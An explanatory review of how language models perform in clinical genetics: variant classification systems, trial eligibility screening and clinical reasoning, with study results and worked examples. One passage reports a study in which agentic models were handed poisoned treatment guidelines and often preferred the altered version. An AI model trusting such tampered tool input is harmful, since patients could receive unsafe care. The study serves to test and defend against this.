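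CATT uses the variant's ClinVar number, which matches only one record, whereas a web search can return pages about similar variants. With web search, GPT-4o sometimes summarized the wrong variant. Du and colleagues write that the database files eliminated such clinically harmful errors, but they also report in their error analysis that GPT-4o could overstate pathogenicity with either method.

Searching the literature does not by itself make a tool reliable. In *Benchmarking generative AI tools for literature retrieval and summarization* (2025), experts graded five tools' summaries of 40 variants without knowing which tool had produced each one. VarChat ranked first and GPT-4o second. Perplexity and ScholarAI, which focus on the literature, ranked lowest on most measures. The results also depended strongly on the number of papers about a variant.

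### Letting fixed rules choose the class

In the systems above, the model writes the conclusion. In another design, the model extracts the evidence and a fixed formula assigns the variant's class. *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) applied this design to variants that change one amino acid in genes linked to hearing loss.

OtoVCE first applies 17 rules to database records and computer predictions, including those of a specialized model trained on protein sequences. If the variant's class is still uncertain, it retrieves papers and asks DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to grade the evidence for three codes. Two are PS3 and BS3, for laboratory experiments. The third is PS4, which applies when a variant is more common in patients than in healthy people. DeepSeek never chooses the class. The formula does that, starting from a 10% probability that the variant causes disease:

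Final odds = starting odds × the likelihood ratio of each criterion, multiplied together

A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic. Very strong evidence is commonly given a ratio of 350, which makes the ratio 18.7 for strong evidence, 4.3 for moderate and 2.1 for supporting. Benign evidence divides the odds by the same amounts.

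The variant discussed earlier has PM2 (moderate), PP3 (supporting) and an experiment that was never validated. The starting odds that it is pathogenic are 1 to 9, and the two valid criteria raise them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%, so the variant is uncertain. If the model counts the experiment as strong evidence, the odds become 18.7 to 1, or 95%, and the variant is classified as likely pathogenic. The formula prevents errors in combining the criteria, such as those GPT-4o made in the VariantBench test by Basharat and colleagues, but it can't correct a misread paper.

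OtoVCE separated pathogenic from benign variants almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, on 1,885 variants that ClinVar dates after January 1, 2024. The specialized protein model alone scored 0.993, so DeepSeek can have added little. Ye and colleagues also tested 8,096 other variants with the protein model's rules turned off. Adding DeepSeek's reading of the literature to the remaining rules raised the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.976 and increased the share of pathogenic variants detected by 5.5 percentage points.

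OtoVCE's final class contradicted the reference answer for only 47 of 4,925 variants. That count evidently excludes variants it left unclassified, since the rules alone had left 2,389 uncertain. Ye and colleagues checked nine of the 47 against current ClinVar records and found that three agreed with OtoVCE, three contradicted it and three had no record. In the three contradicted cases, nearly every prediction program had rated a benign variant as highly damaging. Programs that use similar information can make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

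ARGUS, a system for variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes, limits the language model further. Dutta, Obusan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS*, describe the error that led to its design. An early prototype used a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to interpret predictions of whether the protein SP1 would bind to the DNA at a variant. The model's output described a gain in binding. The predicted probability of binding was 0.007 for the reference DNA and 0.0009 for the variant, so SP1 would almost certainly not bind in either case, and binding was less likely with the variant.

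In ARGUS, fixed code assigns a label to each piece of evidence and determines whether a claim is accepted. The language model writes the report and can also choose which database to query next. The code reports a change in binding only if at least one of the two probabilities reaches 0.5, which rules out the SP1 error. Dutta and colleagues tested ARGUS on four proteins at one variant linked to cancer risk, and it found experimental support for an effect on one protein and abstained on the other three. The test was too small to give an error rate, and Dutta and colleagues note that the final report could still misstate the evidence.

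AIVA has specialized genomics tools and searches the literature live, according to *Benchmarking AIVA (Part 2)*, a post by mamidihealth on the developer's blog. The developers tested a version based on Gemini 3 Pro on 8,387 variants that 35 ClinGen panels had classified. They merged the five classes into three, and AIVA's F1 averaged 80.5% across them. Two programs that apply the ACMG/AMP criteria automatically, BIAS-2015 and InterVar, averaged 75.3% and 60.6%.

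AIVA confused benign variants with pathogenic ones only about 19 times. Its more serious weakness was with uncertain variants. The panels considered 2,851 variants uncertain, and AIVA called 464 of them, or about one in six, pathogenic or likely pathogenic. It was also less accurate than BIAS-2015 for some panels, including the one for the cancer gene TP53, where it scored 48.0% and BIAS-2015 scored 59.4%.

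*AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification*, in *Science Translational Medicine*, makes the strongest claim, reporting performance on par with human experts. *DeepSeek as the paradigm shift in rare disease diagnosis*, a 2025 preprint that may describe an earlier version of the same system, makes a similar claim. The preprint's system gave DeepSeek-R1 a separate knowledge base for each ACMG/AMP rule and was tested on 150 variants that ClinGen experts had curated.

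The preprint also reports 100% specificity on rules that require reading papers, meaning the model never accepted an unmet rule. This would be a large improvement on GPT-4o, which wrongly accepted more than half of the unmet codes in the test by Queen and colleagues. The strength of this evidence depends on how many unmet rules were tested, since a model that made no errors on 30 could still have a true error rate of almost 10%.

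### How much of the gain comes from looking up the answer?

Some tests score a grounded model on facts that its prompt already contains. By a rough count, the TogoVar record directly answers about a third of the 50 question types used to test ChatTogoVar, including which gene a variant is in. The table shows the professionals' average total scores, out of 50, for five of the eight groups of questions.

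| Questions about | GPT-4o alone | With the TogoVar record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 18.6 | 43.4 | 25 |
| Clinical significance | 21.8 | 42.5 | 21 |
| Evolution | 20.3 | 40.4 | 20 |
| Frequency in populations | 26.6 | 42.2 | 16 |
| Comparison with related variants | 21.4 | 33.4 | 12 |

The gain was largest for basic facts that GPT-4o could copy from the record and smallest for comparisons with other variants, which the record doesn't cover. Copying doesn't explain the whole gain, because answers about evolution improved by 20 points even though the record holds very little on that subject. They probably improved because GPT-4o without the record often named the wrong gene and built the rest of its answer on that mistake. The total also includes points for credible sources, which the record supplies.

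The study by Du and colleagues has the same problem. A summary earned full marks for completeness if it included all the relevant information from ClinVar, ClinGen and GenCC, and CATT had just given the model data from those databases. The near-perfect score of 4.94 therefore shows that GPT-4o could transfer facts from a file to a summary, which is useful but different from interpreting a variant.

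ClinGen's panels publish their classifications in ClinVar, so AIVA could also have used live search to look up some of the reference answers instead of working them out, unless the developers blocked those entries. It evidently didn't do this every time, since it was wrong on about 19% of the variants, but its score may still overstate how well it would classify a new variant.

OtoVCE provides the best evidence on what reading the literature adds. The gain was small, but the rules alone already did well, which left little room for improvement. Another experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how hard it is for a model to interpret the papers it is given. They gave DeepSeek the same retrieved papers for 1,930 uncertain variants with two different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, its evidence grades had an AUROC of 0.537 for telling pathogenic variants from benign ones, barely better than chance.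 When the prompt also stated how the variant was predicted to cause disease, the AUROC rose to 0.715.

DeepSeek therefore needed more than the right papers. The hint may have directed it to the relevant passages, but the hint came from the specialized protein model, whose predictions also feed into OtoVCE's rules. The formula treats the criteria as independent, so it could count the same prediction twice.

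Most of the large improvements in these tests probably come from looking up answers. *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models*, a set of slides by Murugan from Baylor College of Medicine, helps explain why. Databases and prediction programs can settle some codes, such as BS1 (too common for the disease) and PP3, but others, such as PS3 and PS4, require someone to read the papers, and a hard variant takes about 80 minutes. A clinic benefits when a model copies a correct classification, but a high score for copying doesn't show that the model can classify a variant nobody has classified before.

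### Errors that remain after grounding

The software can retrieve the wrong record if it looks up a GRCh37 position in GRCh38 or an rsID that covers more than one change. ChatTogoVar's test could not measure how often a lookup fails, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues chose 30 rsIDs so that each had a valid record in the database. A laboratory can catch many wrong records by having software compare the gene, DNA change and protein change in the record with those in the patient's report before the model answers.

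Authors name the same variant in different ways, which makes the right paper harder to find. *Evidence Aggregator* (2025) notes that this causes problems even for LitVar2, a search tool built for variants. In *VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation*, models that read abstracts found 87% to 90% of the papers that tested specific variants in the laboratory. The best F1 was 0.79, which implies that roughly three in ten of the papers they selected were irrelevant. If a model then takes a result for a neighboring variant as evidence about the patient's variant, its conclusion can be wrong even if every fact in its answer comes from a real paper.

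A citation can also be real without supporting the claim. OtoVCE checks every cited paper's catalog number against PubMed, an index of medical papers, and all 3,185 numbers were real. This check, which Ye and colleagues present as a safeguard, is a weak one because OtoVCE had given DeepSeek the papers to cite, so the model only had to copy their numbers. The check also doesn't establish that a paper tested the variant or found what the model reports.

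*Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5*, a 2025 study of cancer variants, found that retrieval improved classification, but that all three models tended to rate evidence as stronger than experts did. To catch exaggerated evidence, a reviewer needs both the reference and the sentence in the cited paper that names the variant and gives the result.

An outdated record causes a different kind of error. If a laboratory reclassifies a variant from uncertain to benign and the system searches an old copy of the database, the model will report "uncertain" and cite its source correctly, but the answer will be wrong. Updating the copy fixes this only if someone has reviewed the evidence since the original classification. ClinVar-BERT, a language model trained on laboratories' written summaries, can help choose which variants experts should review again, according to BWH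 Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026).

Models are also poor at detecting altered documents. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a patient's case and two versions of a treatment guideline, one authentic and one with a single harmful change, such as a missing drug warning. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions.

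The models picked the authentic guideline 82.3% of the time when it came before the altered one and 36.7% of the time when it came after. They often described the two versions as equivalent. They did best when the altered guideline was labeled as an archived version, which suggests that showing the date and status of a database record could help. That finding is tentative, because the paper's counts for the different kinds of alteration add up to more than 10,500. The study also didn't test variant records. A grounded system often supplies only one record, so the model may have nothing to compare it with.

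### Reanalyzing unsolved genomes

Unsolved cases are a useful test because they have no diagnosis on file for the model to copy. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches and reads the web, on 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve (OpenAI, *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children*, 2026). For each case, the model received the patient's symptoms as HPO terms and a filtered table of variants, and had to propose a genetic cause and explain the evidence.

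At least two team members reviewed each candidate using the ACMG/AMP criteria. A finding counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed it and doctors had told the family. The process led to 18 diagnoses, a yield of 4.8%. The yield was 10% among 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions and 1% among 200 cases of sudden unexpected death, many of which may not have had a single genetic cause.

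Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries, meaning that someone outside the research team had already made the diagnosis but the team's records didn't include it. The yield of new diagnoses was 11 in 376, or 2.9%. In several of the 18 cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Looking up the variant helped in these cases because nobody had connected the database entry with the patient.

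Other cases required more than a lookup. In one, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. It proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing, which the table did not list but further sequencing confirmed.

The researchers first tested the workflow on solved cases, running each one twice. It found the correct gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases with various rare conditions, and the correct diagnosis both times in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. They also used solved cases to improve the prompt, so these results may overstate the workflow's accuracy on new cases.

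OpenAI states that the researchers did not measure the false-positive workload, so the share of proposals that experts rejected is unknown. In OpenAI's panel discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, one of the researchers, said that the model usually produces two to six candidate genetic changes per case. As a rough estimate, that would be 750 to 2,260 candidates for 376 cases. Even if each of the 18 diagnoses involved two candidates, more than 95% of the candidates did not lead to a diagnosis. Some of these may yet prove correct. For example, the researchers are still investigating a proposed link between the gene S1PR1 and vitiligo, which causes patches of skin to lose their color.

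The model's stated confidence helped reviewers decide which candidates to examine first. On the solved cases, confidence averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for answers that were wrong or named no cause. The model took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). Catherine Brownstein, another of the researchers, said in the panel discussion that a person can spend several hours on a variant before ruling it out. The study did not measure whether the model saved more search time than reviewers spent checking false leads.

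## Why do models misjudge whether a patient is eligible?

A doctor may want to know whether a patient's genetic variant qualifies them for a clinical trial. A language model can help by checking the patient's record against the trial's eligibility criteria. Recent models interpret most criteria correctly, but they often give a definite answer when the record lacks the information needed to decide.

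### Checking one patient against one trial

An invented trial tests a drug for advanced lung cancer. On April 7, a hospital screens a 61-year-old patient whose record contains these notes:

> Stage IV lung cancer. HER2 exon 20 insertion on sequencing. Last chemotherapy March 3. Platelets 92,000 on March 10, 118,000 on March 31. No fever, pleural effusion or interstitial lung disease.

The software splits the trial's text into separate criteria. The model then looks for evidence about each one and labels it "met", "not met" or "insufficient information".

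| Criterion | Evidence in the record | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Include: aged 18 or over | 61 years old | Met |
| Include: an ERBB2 mutation, or both an EGFR mutation and earlier treatment with osimertinib | HER2 insertion (HER2 is another name for ERBB2) | Met |
| Include: at least 100,000 platelets per microliter in the past 14 days | 118,000 on March 31 | Met |
| Exclude: chemotherapy in the past 28 days | Last dose 35 days ago | Not met |
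| Exclude: interstitial lung disease | "No ... interstitial lung disease" | Not met |
| Exclude: cancer that has spread to the brain | None | Insufficient |

For an exclusion criterion, "met" means that the patient has the disqualifying condition, so the patient passes if the label is "not met".

The last step combines the labels. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trial recruitment, gives a formula for the usual rule, which is that a patient must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. The formula allows only yes or no for each criterion, so it can't handle the missing information about the brain. A safer rule classifies the patient as ineligible if any criterion definitely fails, "insufficient" if none fails but at least one is unknown, and eligible otherwise. This patient's result is "insufficient", and the next step is to find or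 order a brain scan.

TrialGPT, a 2024 system from the US National Institutes of Health, used GPT-4 to label each criterion, explain the label and point to the relevant sentences in the patient's record. Ghosh and colleagues report that it reduced screening time by 42%. Its test set of 1,015 patient-criterion pairs was still in use in 2026.

The survey sorts models' errors by where they arise. A model can miss or misread a fact, a number, a date or a negation. It can also reason badly, for instance by contradicting the record or by deciding before it has the information a criterion requires. Its explanation can also be inconsistent with its answer.

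### Missing information

He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, measured how often models decide before they have enough evidence. They gave Qwen Flash, a fast model from Alibaba, 322 yes-or-no questions about hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized records. The notes did not contain the answer to 142 of the questions, but Qwen gave a definite label to 128 of these, usually "not met". One question was about visual symptoms before admission. The note described an examination in the hospital but not the earlier symptoms, and Qwen answered "not met".

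A model that treats missing information as a "no" can wrongly accept a patient or wrongly reject one. In the invented trial, making this mistake about the brain would let the patient in, because the missing information concerns an exclusion criterion. If the record had no platelet count, the same mistake would keep the patient out.

How often this happens depends on the model and the test. JEV, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of generating text, gave a definite label to only 61 of the same 142 questions. But it was too cautious on the TrialGPT pairs, where it labeled 80 of 495 answerable criteria "insufficient", compared with 25 for Qwen. Letting Qwen reason before answering did not solve the problem, since on the TrialGPT pairs it gained 19 correct labels overall but lost six correct "insufficient" ones.

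Eligibility is hard to judge partly because missing information sometimes does mean "no". A doctor writing a full medical history would normally mention a heart transplant, so leaving it out is good evidence that the patient never had one. The TrialGPT labels allow this kind of inference. A model therefore needs to know which convention applies, but stating it in the prompt may not be enough.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on a rule the researchers wrote for what to assume when information is missing. Across two prompting methods, the models reached the decision the rule required in 63% to 70% of cases without seeing the rule and 65% to 68% with the rule in the prompt. When software picked out the part of the rule that applied to each missing item, the figure rose only to between 71% and 81%. A clinic that wants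 consistent decisions should therefore have ordinary code apply the rule after the model identifies what is missing.

The same paper describes VERDICT, a system that works roughly this way. A language model translates the criteria and the record into logical statements, and a separate program called a solver makes the decision. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answer on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. The researchers traced 31 of these disagreements to missing information and 10 to misread text. In another 14, the reference answer used a looser standard than strict eligibility, so VERDICT may have been right.

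Desai, McNeeley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for automated clinical trial matching in oncology*, also found that incomplete records cause problems. They asked six models 19 common eligibility questions about patients' records and presented the results in April at the annual meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, agreed closely on well-documented criteria such as age, but less when the record was incomplete or the answer required inference. The larger model was more confident in those cases. The other four models gave worse answers. The abstract reports agreement and confidence but not accuracy, so the two models may have agreed on some wrong answers, and the larger model's confidence may not have been justified.

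### Negations, dates and numbers

In the invented record, the word "No" applies to all three conditions after it, although it is next to only the first. A model that misses this would exclude the patient for a lung disease they don't have. In the study by He and colleagues, Qwen made this kind of error when it labeled chest pain "met", although the note listed it among several symptoms that the patient denied.

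To check a time window, a model must find the right event and compare its date with the limit. In one of He and colleagues' cases, a criterion required symptoms to have lasted a certain time. The note listed matching symptoms but not how long the patient had had them, and Qwen still answered "met". In another case, JEV answered "insufficient" although the note described symptoms that began several days before the patient went to the hospital.

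Models have trouble applying thresholds when a record contains several values. The invented patient's platelet count was too low on March 10, but only the later count falls within the 14-day window. In a real case, doctors had decided that an abnormal platelet result was probably an error, but JEV treated it as valid. Qwen once judged that two sodium values met a criterion even though both were below the threshold. It answered correctly when it received all the questions about that patient together, but He and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

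Long criteria combine several of these difficulties. In the PANCR-AI study, reported in *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026) compared the judgments of GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral-7B with those of oncologists. They used 341 patient-trial pairs, drawn from 85 patients at a French cancer center and 12 trials. Two oncologists judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. The models disagreed with the doctors more often on longer criteria. They had particular trouble with relevant past events and with recent conditions that had resolved, but the researchers found no errors in the timing of events relative to the hospital's case meeting.

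The models in PANCR-AI read short summaries, whereas a full record may contain years of notes. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) examined such records for 288 patients. It found that retrieving relevant passages first helped most with criteria such as alcohol abuse, where the evidence was spread across several documents. Retrieval helped less with laboratory values, where a single passage can be enough.

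### "And", "or" and the names of genes

The invented trial accepts patients with an ERBB2 mutation, but accepts those with an EGFR mutation only if they have already been treated with osimertinib. A model would reject this patient if it applied the treatment requirement to both mutations, or if it didn't recognize that HER2 and ERBB2 are the same gene.

*Enhancing biomarker based oncology trial matching using large language models* (Alkhoury, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can extract biomarker requirements from trial descriptions. A biomarker is a change in a chromosome, gene or protein that a trial uses to select patients. One trial accepts tumors that are positive for the estrogen receptor (ER) and have either extra copies of the gene FGFR or a positive HER2 result. A plain list of "ER, FGFR, HER2" omits how these requirements combine, so software might require all three,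 which is too strict, or accept any one, which is too loose.

The table gives F2 scores for 50 test trials. F2 is like F1 but gives more weight to the share of biomarkers found than to precision. For the columns marked "with logic", the model also had to connect the biomarkers correctly with "and" and "or".

| Model | Inclusion, list only | Inclusion, with logic | Exclusion, list only | Exclusion, with logic |
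|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, two prompts in sequence | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Hermes-2-Pro-Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Hermes after further training | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

A 2023 version of GPT-4 found many of the inclusion biomarkers but often connected them wrongly. Hermes, a much smaller open model, did far better on inclusion, although its prompt was worded differently. But Hermes also added exclusion biomarkers that the trial didn't have. Its precision on the exclusion list was 0.42, so more than half of the entries were wrong, and each wrong entry could keep out a patient who had that biomarker. Further training on 156 examples, some written by GPT-4, raised the precision to 0.82.

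More recent systems handle this logic better but not perfectly. VERDICT's translation preserved the meaning of 99.6% of single conditions, but only 94.3% of whole criteria were fully correct. Errors in single conditions could explain this gap on their own only if the average criterion had about 15 conditions. Most criteria have far fewer, so the model probably made most of these errors when joining conditions.

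### Turning criteria into database queries

A hospital can also have a model translate the criteria into a database query that searches all its patients at once. In *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 760 attempts at this, covering 19 trials, eight models and five kinds of prompt. The models, all now old, included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and several small open models.

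Lee and colleagues counted hallucinations in 32.7% of the attempts. The most common type was a real medical code in the wrong category, and 8.3% of the hallucinations they classified were codes that didn't exist. The count is broad because it includes placeholders that openly marked a missing code, which one of the prompts had encouraged. These made up 28.7% of the classified hallucinations. The simplest prompt produced the fewest hallucinations (13.8%), and one with step-by-step guidance produced the most (40.8%).

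A query can run without errors and still select the wrong patients. Lee and colleagues ran four queries from their GPT-4 system on a Korean hospital's database of almost 5 million patients and compared the patients selected with those found using expert-approved lists of codes. They measured overlap as the number of patients found by both methods divided by the number found by at least one.

| Condition | Overlap with the expert list |
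|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.81 |
| Uncontrolled hypertension | 0.18 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.03 |
| Pregnancy | 0 |

The type 2 diabetes query found only about 3% of the patients on the expert list. Every patient it did find was on the list, so a researcher who spot-checked the results would have seen only correct matches. The pregnancy query found none of the right patients. Trials often exclude pregnant patients, and a query like this would fail to exclude them.

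The model's own review would not have reliably exposed these problems. On a scale from 1 to 4, experts rated the queries 3.19 on average for capturing the meaning of the criteria, while the model rated them 3.53.

### How errors add up

A model that is right on 97% of eligibility criteria can still make a mistake on many patients, because a trial may have 20 criteria. If the errors are independent, the model has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of getting all 20 right. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to be right on 99.7% of individual criteria.

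Errors on single criteria are more likely to change the result for an eligible patient than for an ineligible one. Suppose the model labels each of 20 criteria "pass" or "fail", with an independent 3% chance of error on each. An eligible patient passes all 20, so any error leads to a wrong exclusion, which happens 46% of the time. A patient who fails exactly one criterion is wrongly included only if the model makes an error on that criterion and no others. The chance of this is 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹, or about 1.7%.

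Models' errors are not independent, and models don't make both kinds equally often. For six stroke trials, a 2023 system cited by Ghosh and colleagues had an F1 of 0.91 for single criteria and 0.81 for whole trials. Independent errors would probably have caused a larger drop. Errors tend to cluster in difficult records, and a wrong label on one criterion doesn't change the overall result if the patient also fails another.

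*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a strict combining rule changes the errors. Three open models judged eligibility directly, then translated the patient record and trial criteria into logic for a solver. The test sets came from TREC, a program for evaluating search systems, and each contained 100 eligible and 100 ineligible patient-trial pairs. The table shows averages for the three models.

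| Test set | Eligible accepted, model alone | Ineligible rejected, model alone | Eligible accepted, with solver | Ineligible rejected, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 86.7% | 42.3% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| 2022 | 88.7% | 41.3% | 57.3% | 90.0% |
| 2023 | 91.3% | 24.7% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

Without the solver, the models accepted most patients, eligible or not. They were most permissive on the 2023 set, which describes patients through questionnaires with many gaps. The solver rejected far more ineligible patients, but it also rejected more than 40% of the eligible ones in the 2021 and 2022 sets.

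A solver can also be too permissive. It rejects a patient only if it finds a contradiction, so it can accept an ineligible patient when the record doesn't state the disqualifying fact. Qu and colleagues therefore had the model first add facts that the record implies, such as low disability for a patient who walks and shops independently. On the 2023 set, this raised the share of ineligible patients rejected from 69.3% to 75.7%, but lowered the share of eligible patients accepted from 79.3% to 75.7%.

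### Wrong exclusions and wrong inclusions

Trial staff check patients again before enrolling them, so a wrong inclusion usually only wastes their time, though it can put the patient at risk if staff also miss the error. A wrongly excluded patient may miss out on a useful treatment, and the error may go unnoticed because staff have little reason to review patients that the software rejected.

Qu and colleagues calculate what their 2023 results would mean for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are eligible. The models alone would send about 762 patients to staff for review, 716 of them wrongly. The solver would send 268, 230 of them wrongly. But the solver would miss about 12 of the 50 eligible patients, compared with about 4 for the models alone, though Qu and colleagues describe this as "slightly more". Whether almost 500 fewer reviews justify missing the additional patients depends on how much the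 trial could help them.

In PANCR-AI, all three models made more wrong exclusions than wrong inclusions, although Mistral-7B made only two more. (The paper's table has these two columns reversed, since its percentages fit only the counts below.)

| Model | Wrong exclusions, of 180 eligible pairs | Wrong inclusions, of 161 ineligible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 29 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 12 |
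| Mistral-7B | 14 | 12 |

This happened even though both doctors and models had to assume that a patient passed any criterion for which the summary lacked information. The study therefore can't show whether the models would have noticed the missing information. Claessens and colleagues suggest that Mistral did best partly because its training included more French text.

Newer systems help staff more, but they may still add wrong exclusions. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested TrialGPT 2.0, the successor to TrialGPT, on 100 cancer patients and nine trials. Two clinicians reviewed every patient-trial pair, each using the system for half of the patients. The system cut their decision time per patient from 130 seconds to 58. With it, they rated fewer clearly unsuitable trials "highly recommended" (1, down from 14) but more highly suitable trials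 "low fit" (4, up from 2). These counts are too small to show that the system caused more wrong exclusions, but a clinic that tracked only wrong inclusions could not detect such an increase.

People miss suitable trials too. In 2026, Fang and colleagues also ran TrialGPT 2.0 alongside a hospital's usual search for 27 patients. Doctors chose 54 trials from the combined results, 37 of which came only from TrialGPT 2.0. For ten patients, the usual search had found no trial that the doctors chose.

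In three other cases, only the usual search found suitable trials, because TrialGPT 2.0 applied the criteria too literally. It rejected one patient for a trial of first treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The patient's doctors knew that the patient had received it while other doctors mistook the lung tumor for the spread of another cancer. The lung cancer was effectively untreated, so these doctors kept the trial as an option.

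Staff can't reliably find wrong exclusions by reading the model's reasons for them. In the VERDICT study, researchers edited the records of patients whom other language-model systems had rejected, so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The systems then accepted the patient in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid, but faulty edits can't explain most of the failures. To find wrong exclusions, a clinic needs staff to rescreen a random sample of rejected patients from the original records before seeing the model's reasons.

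## Why does clinical reasoning fail when the model knows the medicine?

A model can reach a wrong conclusion even when the patient's record contains every fact needed for the diagnosis and the model has the medical knowledge to interpret each one. It also has to put the facts in order, work out what caused what, keep several diagnoses open and include every necessary step in its plan. Tests of models from 2024 to 2026 have found errors in all of these tasks, although some recent systems do better than physicians on the same cases.

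### A missing fact or a faulty inference

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. A model recommended tetracycline, an antibiotic that doctors avoid in pregnancy because it can affect the baby's teeth and bones. Amoxicillin would have been safe and effective. Either the model had not learned about the risk, or it did not apply what it had learned to a patient whose record showed she was pregnant.

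An auditor can often tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to apply it by asking about the fact alone, such as whether tetracycline is safe at 28 weeks of pregnancy. Grounding the model in a drug reference should help if it answers incorrectly. If it answers correctly, the reference would only repeat what the model can already state, and a better remedy would be a separate step that checks the plan against the patient's pregnancy, allergies and other drugs.

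Kim and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on seven tasks that covered medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. Their definition of hallucination also included illogical output, but they counted only errors that could change a clinical decision. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the seven general models and 51.3% for the four medical ones. The paper's test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

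The paper concludes that safety comes from broad training and reasoning ability more than from medical specialization. Its comparison of general and medical models can't establish this, because the general models included some of the strongest of their time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while several of the medical models were small and old.

The effect of written reasoning is better evidence that models often have knowledge they fail to use. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to work through the problem step by step before answering, significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so its error rate fell by at least three-quarters. The instruction added no medical facts, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

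Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to gaps in knowledge. But a physician who sees that a conclusion doesn't follow from the record still can't tell from the answer alone whether the model also lacked a fact. The percentages also depend on how the graders sorted the errors, and in the paper's review of hospital cases they often disagreed about an error's type.

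Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who work with these tools in late 2024 and received 70 complete responses. They report that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Kim and colleagues call the respondents clinicians in the abstract, but only 23 of the 75 people who took part were physicians, and most of the others were researchers or data analysts. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents must have skipped these questions. Respondents mentioned hallucinations in literature reviews 38 times and in diagnosis 15 times. Of the 59 who rated the impact, 52 called it moderate, low or nonexistent. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how often these errors reach patients.

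### Errors of timing and causation

In one published hospital case, a man had become weak and tired over eight months. His gums bled, he bruised easily and two of his teeth had fallen out. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to put the events in order. It listed the symptoms and linked the lost teeth to a possible nutritional deficiency, but it left out the most likely cause, a stomach bypass operation six years earlier. It also mixed up findings from a clinic visit with those from the emergency department.

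Models from the same year differed greatly in how often they hallucinated when putting events in order. Across 20 hospital cases, the hallucination rate was 24.6% for GPT-4o, 0.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.25% for o1.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) divides reasoning about time into four skills: using the right time window, noticing trends, keeping events in sequence, and judging whether the patient is getting better or worse. A model can fail at any one of these separately. For instance, a kidney test that is slightly abnormal today is alarming if the value has doubled since Monday, but a model that looks only at the latest result would miss the increase.

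Sometimes the model gets the arithmetic wrong. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) asked small models to find the tests a doctor had ordered and work out when each was due. LLaMA-3 8B identified the tests almost perfectly (F1 0.992), but its F1 was only about 0.51 when it also had to match each test to its date. For "in approximately two months", GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, gave a date 304 days in the past. It had apparently moved forward 61 days, past the end of December, but kept the old year (61 − 365 = −304). A system that used ordinary code for the calculation made no such errors.

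Errors about when something began can lead to errors about its cause. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) uses language models to build timelines from psychiatric records. Human reviewers checked the timelines for 52 notes and found 608 timing errors, and 50 of the notes had at least one. In 151 cases, the system had assigned the admission date to a drug that the patient was already taking. A doctor who believed that the hospital had started the drug could blame it for a symptom that began the same day.

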